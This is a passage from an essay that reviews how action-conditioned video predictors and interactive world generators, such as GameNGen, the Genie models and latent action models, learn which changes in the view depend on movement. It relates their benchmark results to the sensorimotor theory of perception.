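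One of the networks compresses the last four frames into 2,048 features, lets the action transform these features, and turns the result into a picture. If hⱼ is a feature before the transformation and h′ᵢ a feature after it, then

h′ᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼₗ hⱼ aₗ + bᵢ,

with the sum running over j and l. W and b are learned numbers, and a is a list with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for every other action. Only the weights for the chosen action survive the multiplication, so the network in effect has a separate matrix for each action, much like Pak's simplified version of the sensorimotor theory. With 18 actions, this would take about 75 million weights. Oh and colleagues therefore used an approximation in which all the actions share 2,048 "factors", and each action determines how strongly each factor contributes.

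They compared this network with a copy that had no action input. In Freeway, the copy predicted the traffic correctly but not the character that the player steers across the road. In Seaquest, the player's submarine vanished from its predictions after a few steps. Except in Seaquest, the copy's average pixel error was still not much higher than the full network's, because the object the player controls fills so little of the screen. If an object covers 100 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, drawing it in the wrong place makes at most 200 pixels wrong, or 0.6% of the picture. A predictor can therefore have a low error while failing to predict the effects of the player's actions.

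A better test was to let the game-playing program play on predicted screens instead of real ones. It scored much higher with the action-conditioned networks than would be expected from the small differences in pixel error. In three of the five games, it still scored well above random play even with 100 steps between updates from the real game.

Oh and colleagues also examined the network trained on Seaquest. About 40% of its factors varied strongly from one action to another. When they ran the network with only these factors, it drew the submarine moving sharply and left the rest of the picture blank. With only the remaining factors, the other objects moved as usual and the submarine stayed where it was. Without any label for the object the player controlled, the network had learned from another program's play to separate the changes that depend on action from those that happen anyway.

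This is good evidence that a predictor can learn a limited kind of contingency from someone else's actions. The viewpoint in Seaquest doesn't move with the submarine, so the network learned how a controlled object moves across a picture, not how a whole view changes when the viewer moves. The researchers also sorted the factors themselves, and the network used the distinction only to draw the next screen.

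### Doom from a recorded player

In a first-person game such as Doom, every step or turn changes the whole picture, as it does for someone walking through a room. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, built a predictor called GameNGen that lets people play Doom without the game's own program. They first trained an agent to play, using a reward meant to produce varied, human-like play rather than the highest score. They recorded the agent throughout its training, starting with its first random key presses, and trained the predictor on 70 million examples from the recordings.

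The predictor is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. Valevski and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and replaced the text with key presses. The model runs at 20 frames per second and generates each frame from the last 64 frames and key presses, which cover a little over three seconds.

During training, the past frames are real, but during play they are the model's own output, so small errors build up. The researchers added random noise to the past frames during training and told the model how much they had added, so it learned to correct faulty frames. Without the added noise, its pictures deteriorated rapidly after 10 to 20 frames.

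Ten people watched short clips of the real game and of GameNGen side by side and tried to pick out the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time with 3.2-second clips, when guessing would give 50%. With clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time. This test measured GameNGen's appearance more than the contingencies between actions and images. The raters didn't play, so they couldn't check whether a key press had its proper effect, and a passive video model with equally good pictures might have done as well.

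Replaying recorded key presses is more informative about contingencies. After a few steps, GameNGen's view usually differed from the real one, mainly because of small errors in how fast the player moved. The model had learned that pressing a key moves the player forward, but its predictions of how far were slightly off. Human players hardly notice such errors because they can see the screen and hold the key a little longer.

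Valevski and colleagues trained a second model on random key presses and tested both models on recordings of people playing. They scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely a predicted picture matches the real one. A drop of three decibels means about twice the squared error.

| Test | Trained on the agent's play | Trained on random play |
|---|---|---|
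| Next frame | 25.06 | 24.42 |
| After 3 seconds, all places | 19.02 | 16.84 |
| After 3 seconds, near the start | 20.94 | 20.20 |
| After 3 seconds, further away | 20.21 | 16.50 |
| After 3 seconds, furthest away | 17.51 | 15.39 |

The model trained on random presses did surprisingly well, but the trained agent's recordings were more useful here because they covered more of the game. Random presses can't be confounded, although a random player seldom gets far. The two models were almost equally good near the start, where both players had been. The gap was widest at a middle distance, which the agent reached much more often than the random player. Both models did worst furthest from the start, and even the agent never explored every part of the game.

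Training on a skilled agent's play can also introduce errors. Valevski and colleagues report that if a user keeps shooting, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the agent usually shot when enemies were present. This is the same error as treating a button press as evidence that a hidden lamp is lit. Part of what GameNGen has learned about the "shoot" key therefore reflects the agent's habits, but the user experiences it as an effect of shooting.

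### Genie and actions inferred from video

Most video on the internet comes without a record of key presses. Google's first Genie, which Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Genie*, learned from 30,000 hours of such video, all of it from two-dimensional platform games. It has no action labels at all, and instead infers a latent action for each pair of frames, a code that stands for whatever changed between them. Training and use go as follows:

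1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes.
2. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reproduce the next frame. Its errors train both networks.
3. A much larger network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next frame from the past frames and the codes.
4. In use, the encoder and decoder are gone. The user supplies a first picture and picks a code from 0 to 7 at each step, and the dynamics model draws the result.

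The codes come to represent actions mainly because there are so few of them. Choosing one of eight codes conveys three bits of information, whereas an uncompressed frame at Genie's resolution takes about 345,000 bits. The encoder therefore can't send the decoder the whole next frame, and has to send the three bits that most help the decoder predict it. In a platform game, those bits often indicate whether the character went left, went right or jumped.

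Users don't know at first what each code does, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that each code kept its meaning from one starting picture to another. The user is in the same position as O'Regan and Noë's engineers, who press buttons and watch the panel. In one generated landscape, a single code moved the foreground a lot, the middle distance less and the background hardly at all. A view changes in this way when the viewer moves sideways, and Genie learned this without a record of anyone's actions.

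To measure how much the codes matter, Bruce and colleagues generate a video twice, once with the codes that the encoder infers from the real video and once with random codes. They then compare both with the real video:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real, inferred codes) − PSNR(real, random codes).

At the fourth frame, a version of Genie scored 1.91 on platform games, so random codes gave about 1.55 times the squared error. A version trained on videos of robot arms scored 2.07. According to *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), training on more diverse play raised a related model's score from 0.70 to 1.89.

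A high score shows that the codes affect the picture, but they may not represent actions. Suppose clouds drifted left or right at random behind the character, and the encoder's codes recorded which way they went. Random codes would then send the clouds the wrong way and lower the second PSNR, so the score would be positive even though no code affected the character.

Bruce and colleagues have more direct evidence that some codes correspond to actions. They used the encoder to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, and trained a policy to imitate the codes. With only 200 examples of the expert's real actions to translate codes into key presses, the policy scored as well as one trained entirely on real actions. The translation did not depend on what was on the screen, so each code must have corresponded to much the same key throughout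 the game. But in a game like CoinRun, the player's actions cause nearly all the changes on the screen.

### Whether a code for change is an action

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested videos that also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. They recorded four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, in front of moving background videos, with a shaking camera and changing body colours. They inferred latent actions with LAPO, a method much like Genie's, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then used a few labelled recordings to translate the latent actions into real movements. These policies did worse than policies trained on the few labelled recordings alone.

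Improvements to the method made it eight times easier to recover the real actions from the codes, but the policies were still only slightly better than simple imitation. Performance rose much more when Nikulin and colleagues labelled about 2.5% of the data and used these labels earlier, while the codes were still forming. It increased about fourfold, to 44% of what imitation achieves when every action has a label. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC, which go on to choose actions, also learn from video of which only a small part is labelled.

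A narrow code hurt performance in these tests. It works for Genie because the player's action is usually the most useful thing to encode about a platform game. If a crowd is walking past in the background, the crowd's movement may be more useful to encode. Nikulin and colleagues got better results by widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, so that it could hold the action along with everything else that changed. But such a code is hardly an action any more, even if one can extract the action from it.

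Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse latent action models in which every network is linear and find that they behave much like principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the agent's movement changes the picture with a variance of 1, the background changes it independently with a variance of 4, and the code can carry only one number. Encoding the movement leaves an error of 4 and encoding the background leaves an error of 1, so training produces a code for the background. Training therefore favours whatever changes the picture most, whether or not an agent caused the change.

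The codes can also carry the appearance of the next frame. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) used videos of a robot arm and edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movement. They inferred a code from a frame of the first robot followed by a frame of the second, then used the decoder to continue from the first robot's frame. The resulting picture resembled the second robot, whereas a code that carried only the movement should have produced the first robot in its new position. The picture's match to the first robot's correct next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than usual, while its match to the second robot's frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than that of an ordinary reconstruction of that robot.

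In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the prediction target. They recorded each scene of a simulated robot twice, with and without a moving background. When the networks saw the cluttered frames but had to predict the clean ones, the codes were as good as those learned without clutter. Real video has no clean version, so the researchers asked a model trained on images and text to attend to the robot arm and ignore the background, and used its internal description of the next frame as the target. This increased the robot's success rate by up to six times. The information about which moving thing was the agent came from the written instruction rather than the video.

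The latest remedy, from Xie, Feng and colleagues' *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026), needs neither labels nor instructions. They train a compact summary of each frame to identify that frame among others from a moment earlier or later. Walls and the robot's colour look the same in all these frames and don't help, so the summary comes to contain mainly the agent's pose. To test the result, they froze either the agent's motion or the background's and measured how much the codes changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined response with LAPO and 40% with Nikulin and colleagues' improved method. That share fell to 25% when the improved method also had 128,000 action labels, and to 9% with the new summaries. The real actions could still be decoded more accurately from the labelled method's codes in three of four tasks, and equally well in the fourth. The remedy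 presumably relies on the agent's pose to distinguish one moment from the next, so it should help less on a street where many people are moving.

A learner can also use information about who was acting. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) works out when a learner can in principle recover actions from several demonstrators' videos if it knows who made each one. In the earlier example, the two worlds' videos look alike because a colour advances in half of all seconds in both, by itself in the first world and when a player presses a key in the second. If the learner also sees videos of another player, who presses the key in only a tenth of all seconds, the colour in those videos still changes half of the time in the first world but only a tenth of the time in the second. The learner can then conclude that the players cause the changes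 in the second world. This works only if the players differ in nothing but their actions. If one of them always played in front of a busier background, the learner would mistake the background for something that player did.

A latent action is at best a guess at an action, because a pair of frames doesn't show whether someone's action caused the change between them. Every method that recovers actions well adds an assumption or outside information. Genie is therefore weaker evidence than the Atari networks that a predictor can learn which changes depend on movement. It shows that a model can learn from video alone what happens to the foreground and background when a viewpoint moves, but in platform games the player's actions cause most of the changes, which makes the task easier.

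### Predictors that ignore their action input

Recording the true actions does not guarantee that a predictor will use them. Suppose that in a given situation a player goes left with probability p and otherwise right, and that the two results differ by a distance d. A predictor that ignores the action does best by predicting the average, and its mean squared error is then

p(1 − p)d².

If the player goes left half of the time, the error from ignoring the action is 0.25d², so training favors using the action. If the player goes left 95% of the time, the error is only 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much, and if the player always goes left, it is zero. The object must also be large enough for the error to matter, as the Atari experiments show. The incentive is therefore weakest for small effects of actions that the player nearly always takes.

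Changing how the action enters the network can help, though it does not change what training rewards. Oh and colleagues had the action multiply the network's features. Bruce and colleagues found that adding Genie's action codes to the network's internal features gave users more control than the common practice of attaching the action to the frame as an extra input.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, change the training objective itself, and cite O'Regan and Noë for the idea that a model should respect sensorimotor contingencies. Their predictor does not draw pictures. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, the state, and the predictor estimates the next state from the present state and the action. A model of this kind can cheat by giving every frame the same state, which makes prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, another network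 has to work out from two successive states which action came between them. Training minimises

(error in the next state) + λ × (error in the recovered action),

where λ sets the importance of the second term. The states must then retain whatever the action changed.

In a simple test world, the action moved one dot while a second dot moved at random. The model's states recorded the position of the first dot but not the second. In another test, a triangle drifted and turned, and the researchers varied which of these movements the model received as actions. They trained a separate network to redraw the triangle from the states. When the actions controlled both position and rotation, the network drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. When the actions controlled only position and the triangle turned at random, it drew a round blur in the right place. When the model received no actions,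 its states contained nothing useful.

What the model retained thus depended on what the actions could do, even though it chose none of them and learned from a record of random movements. This supports the view that contingencies can be learned from another agent's actions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the language of the sensorimotor theory.

But the result also differs from human vision in a way that matters for the theory, since people can see which way a weathervane is pointing even though they can't turn it. O'Regan and Noë's account can explain this, because the image still changes lawfully when the viewer moves their eyes or walks round the weathervane. The triangle's world has no viewer who could move, so the only contingencies available are those of pushing the triangle. A model trained to retain only what an action changes may therefore leave out too much to be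 a good model of seeing. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that it may discard information that other tasks require, and consider this a feature. Actions may also affect something only occasionally. In Push-T, where the agent can turn a block only by touching it, the states accounted for 88% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 99% for a similar model with a different safeguard against cheating.

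When used to plan movements, the model did about as well as that alternative on three two-dimensional tasks. It did better on a three-dimensional task in which a robot gripper moves a cube, succeeding 84% of the time compared with 59% for the alternative. *CF-JEPA* (2026) builds on the same idea but separates the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the state, and reports that this makes the model more robust.

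Neither change can supply actions that the player never took. If a player always steps towards the centre of a bump, the position alone reveals the action. The network that recovers actions can then succeed even if the states retain no trace of the step, and the predictor can still ignore the action it is given. When Nam and colleagues tested models, including that of Ivashkov and colleagues, on new combinations of familiar states and actions, they found failures in every family of models. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that the states may retain information about something an action doesn't cause if the player's habits link the two.

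### Body movements, touch and muscle signals

Bai, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction*, trained a predictor called PEVA on video from people who wore a camera and a motion-capture suit during everyday activities. Each action is a list of 48 numbers: three for how far the whole body moved and three for the rotation of each of 15 upper-body joints. The model can show how the view changes when a person turns round, or how a hand comes into view when raised. These sensorimotor contingencies are much closer to those of human vision than the ones available to a player with four arrow keys. Like Genie and GameNGen, PEVA made none of the movements it learned from.

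However, a change of pose differs slightly from a motor command. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, it belongs to the position of the body, which depends on the surroundings as well as on the command. For example, if someone pushes a door that may be locked and the recorded arm moves forward, the door must have opened, so PEVA's input already contains part of what it has to predict. A predictor that received the command instead would have to predict from the past frames whether the door would open.

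Muscle signals are closer to the motor command than movement is, because they show how hard someone is pushing on a door even if it doesn't move. In *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation*, Li and Torralba (2025) give a video predictor a person's muscle activity along with body and hand movements, force and touch. They report that the combination makes the predicted video more accurate and slows its drift away from the real one.

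Force and touch are mostly results of action, like the pressure of a squeezed sponge on the fingers. Li and Torralba's model takes pressure as input and predicts the picture. It may learn how a sponge looks when the fingers press it with a certain force, but a model would have to predict the pressure from the movement to learn how softness feels.

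## Genie and other interactive video generators in use

A user can try movements that nobody recorded in a generator that runs live and see whether the picture changes as it should. Such tests are the main evidence available about Google's newer Genie models, because the company has published little about how it trained them.

### What happens when a user presses a key

Genie 2 turns a single picture into a three-dimensional scene that a person or an AI agent can move through with a keyboard and mouse. As Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues explain in *Genie 2* (2024), it generates the scene one frame at a time:

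1. A large network receives the key press along with compressed versions of the frames so far.
2. It generates a compressed next frame by diffusion, the method that GameNGen uses.
3. A decoder expands this into the picture that the user sees.
4. The compressed frame joins the earlier ones, and the cycle starts again.

To make the controls more responsive, Genie 2 also uses a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, a network makes one prediction with the action and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference. The probability of each possible next frame becomes proportional to

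p(frame | past frames) × [p(frame | past frames, action) / p(frame | past frames)]^w,

where w sets the strength of the exaggeration, and w = 1 gives the ordinary action-conditioned prediction. Suppose the view turns left in 30% of predictions made without the action, and in 60% when the user presses "left". With w = 2, it turns left 84% of the time. A generator of this kind therefore contains a passive video model as well as an action-conditioned one, and its controls can be more reliable than the ones in the recordings it learned from.

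Parker-Holder and colleagues report that Genie 2's scenes stay consistent for up to a minute, although most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives the resolution as 360p and adds that errors often appeared well before a minute had passed. In one published outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the user isn't pressing anything.

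Genie 3 starts from a written description and runs in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that it produces 24 frames per second at 720p, or one about every 42 milliseconds. Each frame has to take account of the path so far. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model must use relevant information from among some 1,440 earlier frames, whereas GameNGen used only the last 64. They say that scenes remain largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. Genie 3 maintains this consistency without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene.

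Users can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent in the scene does not necessarily perform these events itself, and that it can still perform only a limited range of actions directly.

Genie 4 reached testers in October 2026 and subscribers in November. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can change the weather, add characters or move the camera by typing while the scene runs. The model therefore has to infer from the text whether to change the viewpoint or the scene itself. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate sound. Sound adds further contingencies, since a waterfall should get louder as the user approaches it. Google DeepMind says that the sound still needs to be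 more accurate and that the model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction.

Google DeepMind has said very little about how these models learned what a key press does. It says Genie 2 learned from a large video dataset, and its announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 don't describe the training data. The first Genie inferred latent actions from unlabelled video, while GameNGen learned from recorded key presses. The later Genies could have used either method or both. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the training data met the conditions for learning from other agents' actions, and have to judge the models by their behaviour.

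### Looking away and looking back

If you turn away from a tree and then turn back, the tree is still there. People rarely think about this contingency because it is so dependable. It is an example of Poincaré's observation that one movement can cancel the sensory change caused by another. Turning 90 degrees left and then 90 degrees right should restore the original view, except for anything that moved in the meantime.

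This test is hard for a frame predictor because the latest frame doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a user turns 30 degrees to the left, then another 50, then 80 to the right. To draw the tree again, the model needs a record of what the tree looked like and a way to work out that the three turns add up to zero. An action input helps with the turns but doesn't include what the tree looked like.

Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft from 2024, did not preserve scenery that left the player's view. It created a completely new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground (Willison, *Genie 2*, 2024). A frame full of blue sky is compatible with almost any landscape, so a model that relies on its most recent frames has to invent one. Genie 2 could redraw things that had been out of view. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter show a building at the start of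 a run, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds. The trees to its left stay the same as they go in and out of view. The developers chose these examples, so they show that the models can preserve scenery but not how often they do.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4. The drift becomes more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex text edits and as the user moves through a scene. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected three examples that viewers had spotted in Google's own footage:

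- A second castle appears as the camera moves in a scene with a dragon.
- A castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds.
- A motorcycle rider who had no helmet acquires one.

Google's prompt for the motorcycle scene specified a driver without a helmet and a passenger with one, so the text made clear what should have stayed the same. These are informal observations of shortened clips and don't show how common such errors are. Popular AI adds that they don't show that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space, since a model could have one and still use it unreliably.

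### Measuring control and consistency

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, including Genie 3, on 1,006 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. To measure control, it estimated the camera's movement from the video, translated that movement back into key presses for every group of four frames, and compared these with the keys actually pressed. Its strict measure requires an exact match, so a camera that turns slightly while moving forward is counted as wrong when only the forward key was pressed.

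In first-person scenes, Genie 3 matched the command exactly 62.0% of the time, which put it ninth, while the best model, LingBot-World, reached 91.2%. But Genie 3 came third on a measure of the overall shape of the camera's path, with 88.8 out of 100. So a model can go roughly the right way while responding late or wrongly to individual key presses. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Genie 3 had to be tested through Google's own product and the models differ in resolution and frame rate.

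Measuring consistency on return is harder, because a model that overshoots its turns doesn't come back to the same viewpoint. If one simply compared the first frame with the last, bad control would look like bad memory. Xu, Sui and colleagues therefore find the moment when the camera really turned back. They reconstruct the scene as a cloud of points, once from the outward journey and once from the return, and align the two clouds. Even an unchanged scene never produces identical clouds, so they compare the mismatch with the normal spacing of the points:

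retention = (spacing of points in the outward cloud) / (average distance from an outward point to the nearest return point),

with a maximum of 1. If the spacing is 2 centimetres and the average distance is 4, retention is 0.5. A second ratio runs from the return cloud to the outward one and penalises anything that appears only on the way back. A vanished tree would lower the retention, and an extra castle would lower the other ratio. The final score is low if either ratio is low. Since it depends on shape, a door that changed from red to blue would not affect it.

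The table gives first-person scores out of 100. The control score combines the strict measure, a more lenient version, and the shape of the path.

| Model | Control, runs up to 15 s | Control, runs over 30 s | Return, runs up to 15 s | Return, runs over 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google) | 77.3 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 (NVIDIA) | 92.2 | 89.3 | 73.7 | 53.9 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 88.7 | 87.0 | 67.1 | 41.3 |
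| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | 93.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 38.1 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 (Skywork) | 92.3 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 29.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 41.3 |

Control hardly declines as runs get longer, but consistency on return falls by more than a third on average. In long runs, Matrix-Game 3.0 still responds well to key presses but loses most of what it drew earlier. Genie 3 has the best return score in both columns despite its weak control. Responding correctly to the current command and keeping things in place while they are out of view are therefore largely separate abilities, and an action input mainly provides the first.

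*WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 500 cases, giving them all the same commands. Xu, Sui and colleagues also tested seven of these models. *WorldMark* left out Genie 3 because people could operate it only by hand through a website. In realistic first-person scenes, eight of the ten models scored above 88 out of 100 for moving in the commanded direction. But some models had learned only some contingencies. HY-GameCraft 1.0 scored 89.1 when told to walk forwards, backwards or sideways, but only 2.7 when told to turn. Picture quality was also not a reliable guide to control. Yume 1.5 had the best picture quality in these scenes but the lowest score for direction of movement, 51.9.

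Xu, Lin and colleagues test memory by comparing the appearance of the outward and return views instead of their geometry. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) also sends models round closed paths, but Xu, Lin and colleagues object that it pairs frames by elapsed time, which mismatches them if a model travels back faster than it went out. They instead pair frames at which the picture has moved by the same total amount. The ten models scored between 72.2 and 93.4. When human judges preferred one of two videos, they agreed with this measure 93.3% of the time. The measure excludes journeys on which the model responded badly to the commands, so the scores describe memory only where control worked.

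### Whether movements add up

In *StrideWorld*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether movement in 15 openly available models follows regularities such as reaching the same place when the same steps are taken in a different order. For each model, they measured how far each command moved the camera over its first four presses, which they call the command's stride, and used that model's strides to predict where longer routes should end. If each press of "forward" moves the camera half a metre and each press of "right" moves it a quarter of a metre, four presses of "forward" and two of "right" should take it two metres forward and half a metre to the right, in any order.

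When the test held a single key down for 16 steps, 12 of the 14 models with a measurable stride kept a steady pace. The models had much more trouble with combinations of keys. In four of the 14, the camera got stuck for at least one step on more than a third of the routes, most often just after a change of command. Only two models, HY-World 2.0 and Lyra 2.0, ended more than three quarters of their routes within one stride of the predicted endpoint, and most of the others did so on fewer than a quarter. Many models have therefore learned what each key does, but not fully how movements combine in space.

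Wang and colleagues also checked whether the scene keeps its shape. They started from pictures with known distances to every surface, tracked points on those surfaces through the generated video, and measured how far the points strayed from where they would be in a rigid scene. The errors were 1.6 to 7.3 times as large as in a correct rendering along the same camera path. In Lyra 2.0, which stores an explicit three-dimensional record of what it has shown, most of the error came from a wrong initial estimate of depth, after which the scene stayed rigid. The models that kept their scenes most rigid were no better than the rest at combining movements.

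A small amount of extra training fixed much of the trouble with routes. Wang and colleagues trained two of the models further on 112 computer-rendered clips in which every command moved the camera by an exact amount. The share of routes on which the camera got stuck fell from 72.0% to 11.2% in one model and from 57.9% to 23.1% in the other. Since the models improved after training on camera paths that the researchers had chosen, much of the original failure came from poor records of movement rather than from the models' lack of movements of their own. The first model kept about four fifths of its improvement when Wang and colleagues randomly varied the step lengths in its clips, so most of the benefit came from having every command move the camera at all.

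Genie 3's prediction when a user presses "forward" also depends on the body that the picture suggests. Xu, Sui and colleagues noticed that the model was less likely to let the viewer pass through walls when the viewer was shown holding something, such as a cup or a weapon. Describing the viewer as human in the text did not fully remove the difference. They suggest that the model relies partly on visual associations in its training data and has not fully learned that walls are solid. Another possibility is that it infers what kind of viewer the scene has, since in games and films a free-floating camera often passes through walls, while a character holding a cup does not.

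### Who explores the generated world

However accurate these predictions become, a generator in use only responds to movements that its user chooses. This is clearest when the user is another AI system. SIMA is a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in three-dimensional games. In one demonstration, Parker-Holder and colleagues placed it in a Genie 2 scene with a red door and a blue door and told it to open one or the other. SIMA chose which keys to press based on each frame, and Genie 2 generated the frames that followed. They also used SIMA to check Genie 2's consistency by telling the agent to turn around or go behind a house.

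Parker-Holder and Fruchter did the same with Genie 3, and say that, like any other environment, the model "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. This comparison fits the equations that Buhrmann and colleagues use. SIMA supplies the internal state and the motor command, and the generator supplies everything else: the surroundings, the body that moves through them and the camera that registers the view. SIMA's role would be the same in an ordinary video game, and the generator's role would be the same if a person replaced SIMA. In O'Regan and Noë's missile example, the generator would be the sky, the enemy aircraft, and the missile's body and camera, but not the part that steers.

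An interactive video generator can't misperceive the scene it generates, because the scene exists only in what it draws. O'Regan and Noë describe the world as an outside memory, which people can consult by looking again instead of storing every detail of a scene. Someone who misremembers a square tower as round can correct the mistake by looking back at it. If Genie 4 redraws the tower as round, the tower in that scene is now round, and the generator has only its own frames to look back at. Its output can still be inconsistent, or fail to match the prompt or the real world.

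Google DeepMind's remark about goals means only that nobody gives Genie 3 the agent's instructions. The agent's actions can still reveal its goal. Someone who runs straight towards a door, for example, probably wants to open it. A generator that learned from players who usually succeeded might make the door open more often than it should, much as GameNGen makes enemies appear when a user keeps shooting. The generator would then be a biased environment, but the goal of opening the door would still be the agent's.

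### Could the generator be a perceiver as well?

One reply is that a generator does more than an environment. It takes in frames and actions, and it has to track the viewpoint's position to show the same tree when the view returns to it. The real sky shifts in a missile's view when the missile turns, with no tracking needed. The generator's tracking is real knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, and on Seth's 2014 theory it may be all that mastery requires.

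Like these generators, an ordinary game engine takes in key presses and tracks the viewpoint, but few people would say it sees the game. The generator differs because it has no stored map and must work from pictures. After the first frame, though, those pictures are its own output. The only new information from outside is what the user presses or types, so the generator never has to detect how anything looks.

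The first frame can be an exception, because Genie 2 can start from a photograph of a real place. It then has to interpret the scene well enough to continue it, for example by recognising that the arrow keys should move a robot and not the trees behind it. This is the closest a generator comes to perceiving its surroundings, but it happens only once, and what follows is closer to imagining than to seeing. If the user turns to a part of the scene that the photograph doesn't show, the generator makes something up, and no later photograph corrects it.

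A more radical reply is that the frames could be described as the generator's actions and the key presses as its sensory input. The loop is closed from the generator's side too, because what it draws affects what the user presses next. On this description, its sensorimotor contingencies would be regularities in how users respond to pictures, such as a tendency to shoot when an enemy appears. Buhrmann and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as a convention, so their equations do not rule this out.

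A frame predictor of this kind has no use for such regularities, because its training rewards frames that match recordings, whatever users do next. It doesn't draw an enemy to make someone shoot, or open a door to see whether they will go through. The loop may give it something like a habitat in Buhrmann and colleagues' sense, but it has no task that would turn its patterns into coordinations. A generator that learned to choose frames for their effect on users, for example to keep them playing, would be a much better candidate, but the contingencies it mastered would concern human behaviour rather than how a view changes with movement.

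A character in Genie 4 can talk with the user and respond to what happens, which may make it seem like a candidate sensorimotor system too. But the generator draws this behaviour in the same way as it draws a tree bending in the wind. When a character turns to look at the user, the model doesn't need to work out the view through the character's eyes, because it only has to show what someone who was looking would do.

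### Genie 4's guiding model

According to Popular AI, Genie 4 adds a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that plans the steps of an event and checks the frames as they arrive to see whether each step has happened. If a user asks for a magician to make a peacock disappear from a box, the language model might plan for the magician to cover the box, wait until the frames show this, and only then have Genie show the box empty.

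This arrangement senses and acts. The guiding model's next action depends on what it has just seen, which depends partly on its earlier actions, so the loop is closed. The arrangement also has a task, set by the user's request, and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. If planning the steps involves predicting their results, it also satisfies much of the stricter requirement that predictions should guide action.

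However, the frame generator's own role does not change. Genie 4 is an environment for the guiding model, as Genie 3 was for SIMA. If the two are counted as a single system, the frames are internal to it and its only outside input is the user's commands, so it resembles someone making up a story and checking it for mistakes. The guiding model could still affect consistency. Google DeepMind says that Gemini models help to keep a simulation coherent, so a future test of whether Genie 4's towers keep their shape would measure both models together, not just the frame predictor.

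The guiding model's actions also fit the sensorimotor theory poorly. Making a peacock disappear changes the scene directly, like a command that makes it rain, so the regularities concern how descriptions change a scene. In another experiment, which comes closer to bodily movement, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a robot's task in detail, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Popular AI describes a version in which a humanoid robot plays checkers. But a caption about moving a piece doesn't specify the robot's joint angles. Genie 4 generates the movement as well as its result, so it does part of what a policy would normally do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Gemini has learned how a particular arm movement would change the view.

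Watching frames also falls short of exploring. If a planned event happens behind the camera, a perceiver in the scene could turn around to check on it. In ordinary use, though, the user steers the camera, so the guiding model sees only the view the user chooses. It can change what is in the scene, but it doesn't control its viewpoint, much like the kitten carried in the gondola in Held and Hein's experiment.

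## Agents that choose actions by their own predictions

When engineers combine a predictor with a policy, a single system can choose a movement, sense the result and choose again. For the sensorimotor theory, it matters whether such an agent acts on a world outside its own model, whether its training data came from its own actions, and whether it uses predictions when it chooses actions or used them only during training.

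### Practice inside a predictor

The racing agent in *World Models* used its predictor while it drove, but did not simulate possible futures. Its controller read the predictor's memory, which holds the information the predictor uses to forecast the next frame. With this memory, the agent averaged 906 points per race. When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the controller only the compressed current frame, the agent wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632. A more complex controller without the memory averaged 788, making up part of the difference.

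A second agent learned entirely in imagined rollouts. In a Doom scenario called Take Cover, the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. A program played 10,000 rounds at random, and the predictor learned from the recordings to estimate the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller to survive as long as possible in the predictor's version of the room. In the real game, the best controller survived about 1,100 steps on average. The task counts as solved at 750 steps, and random play lasted about 210.

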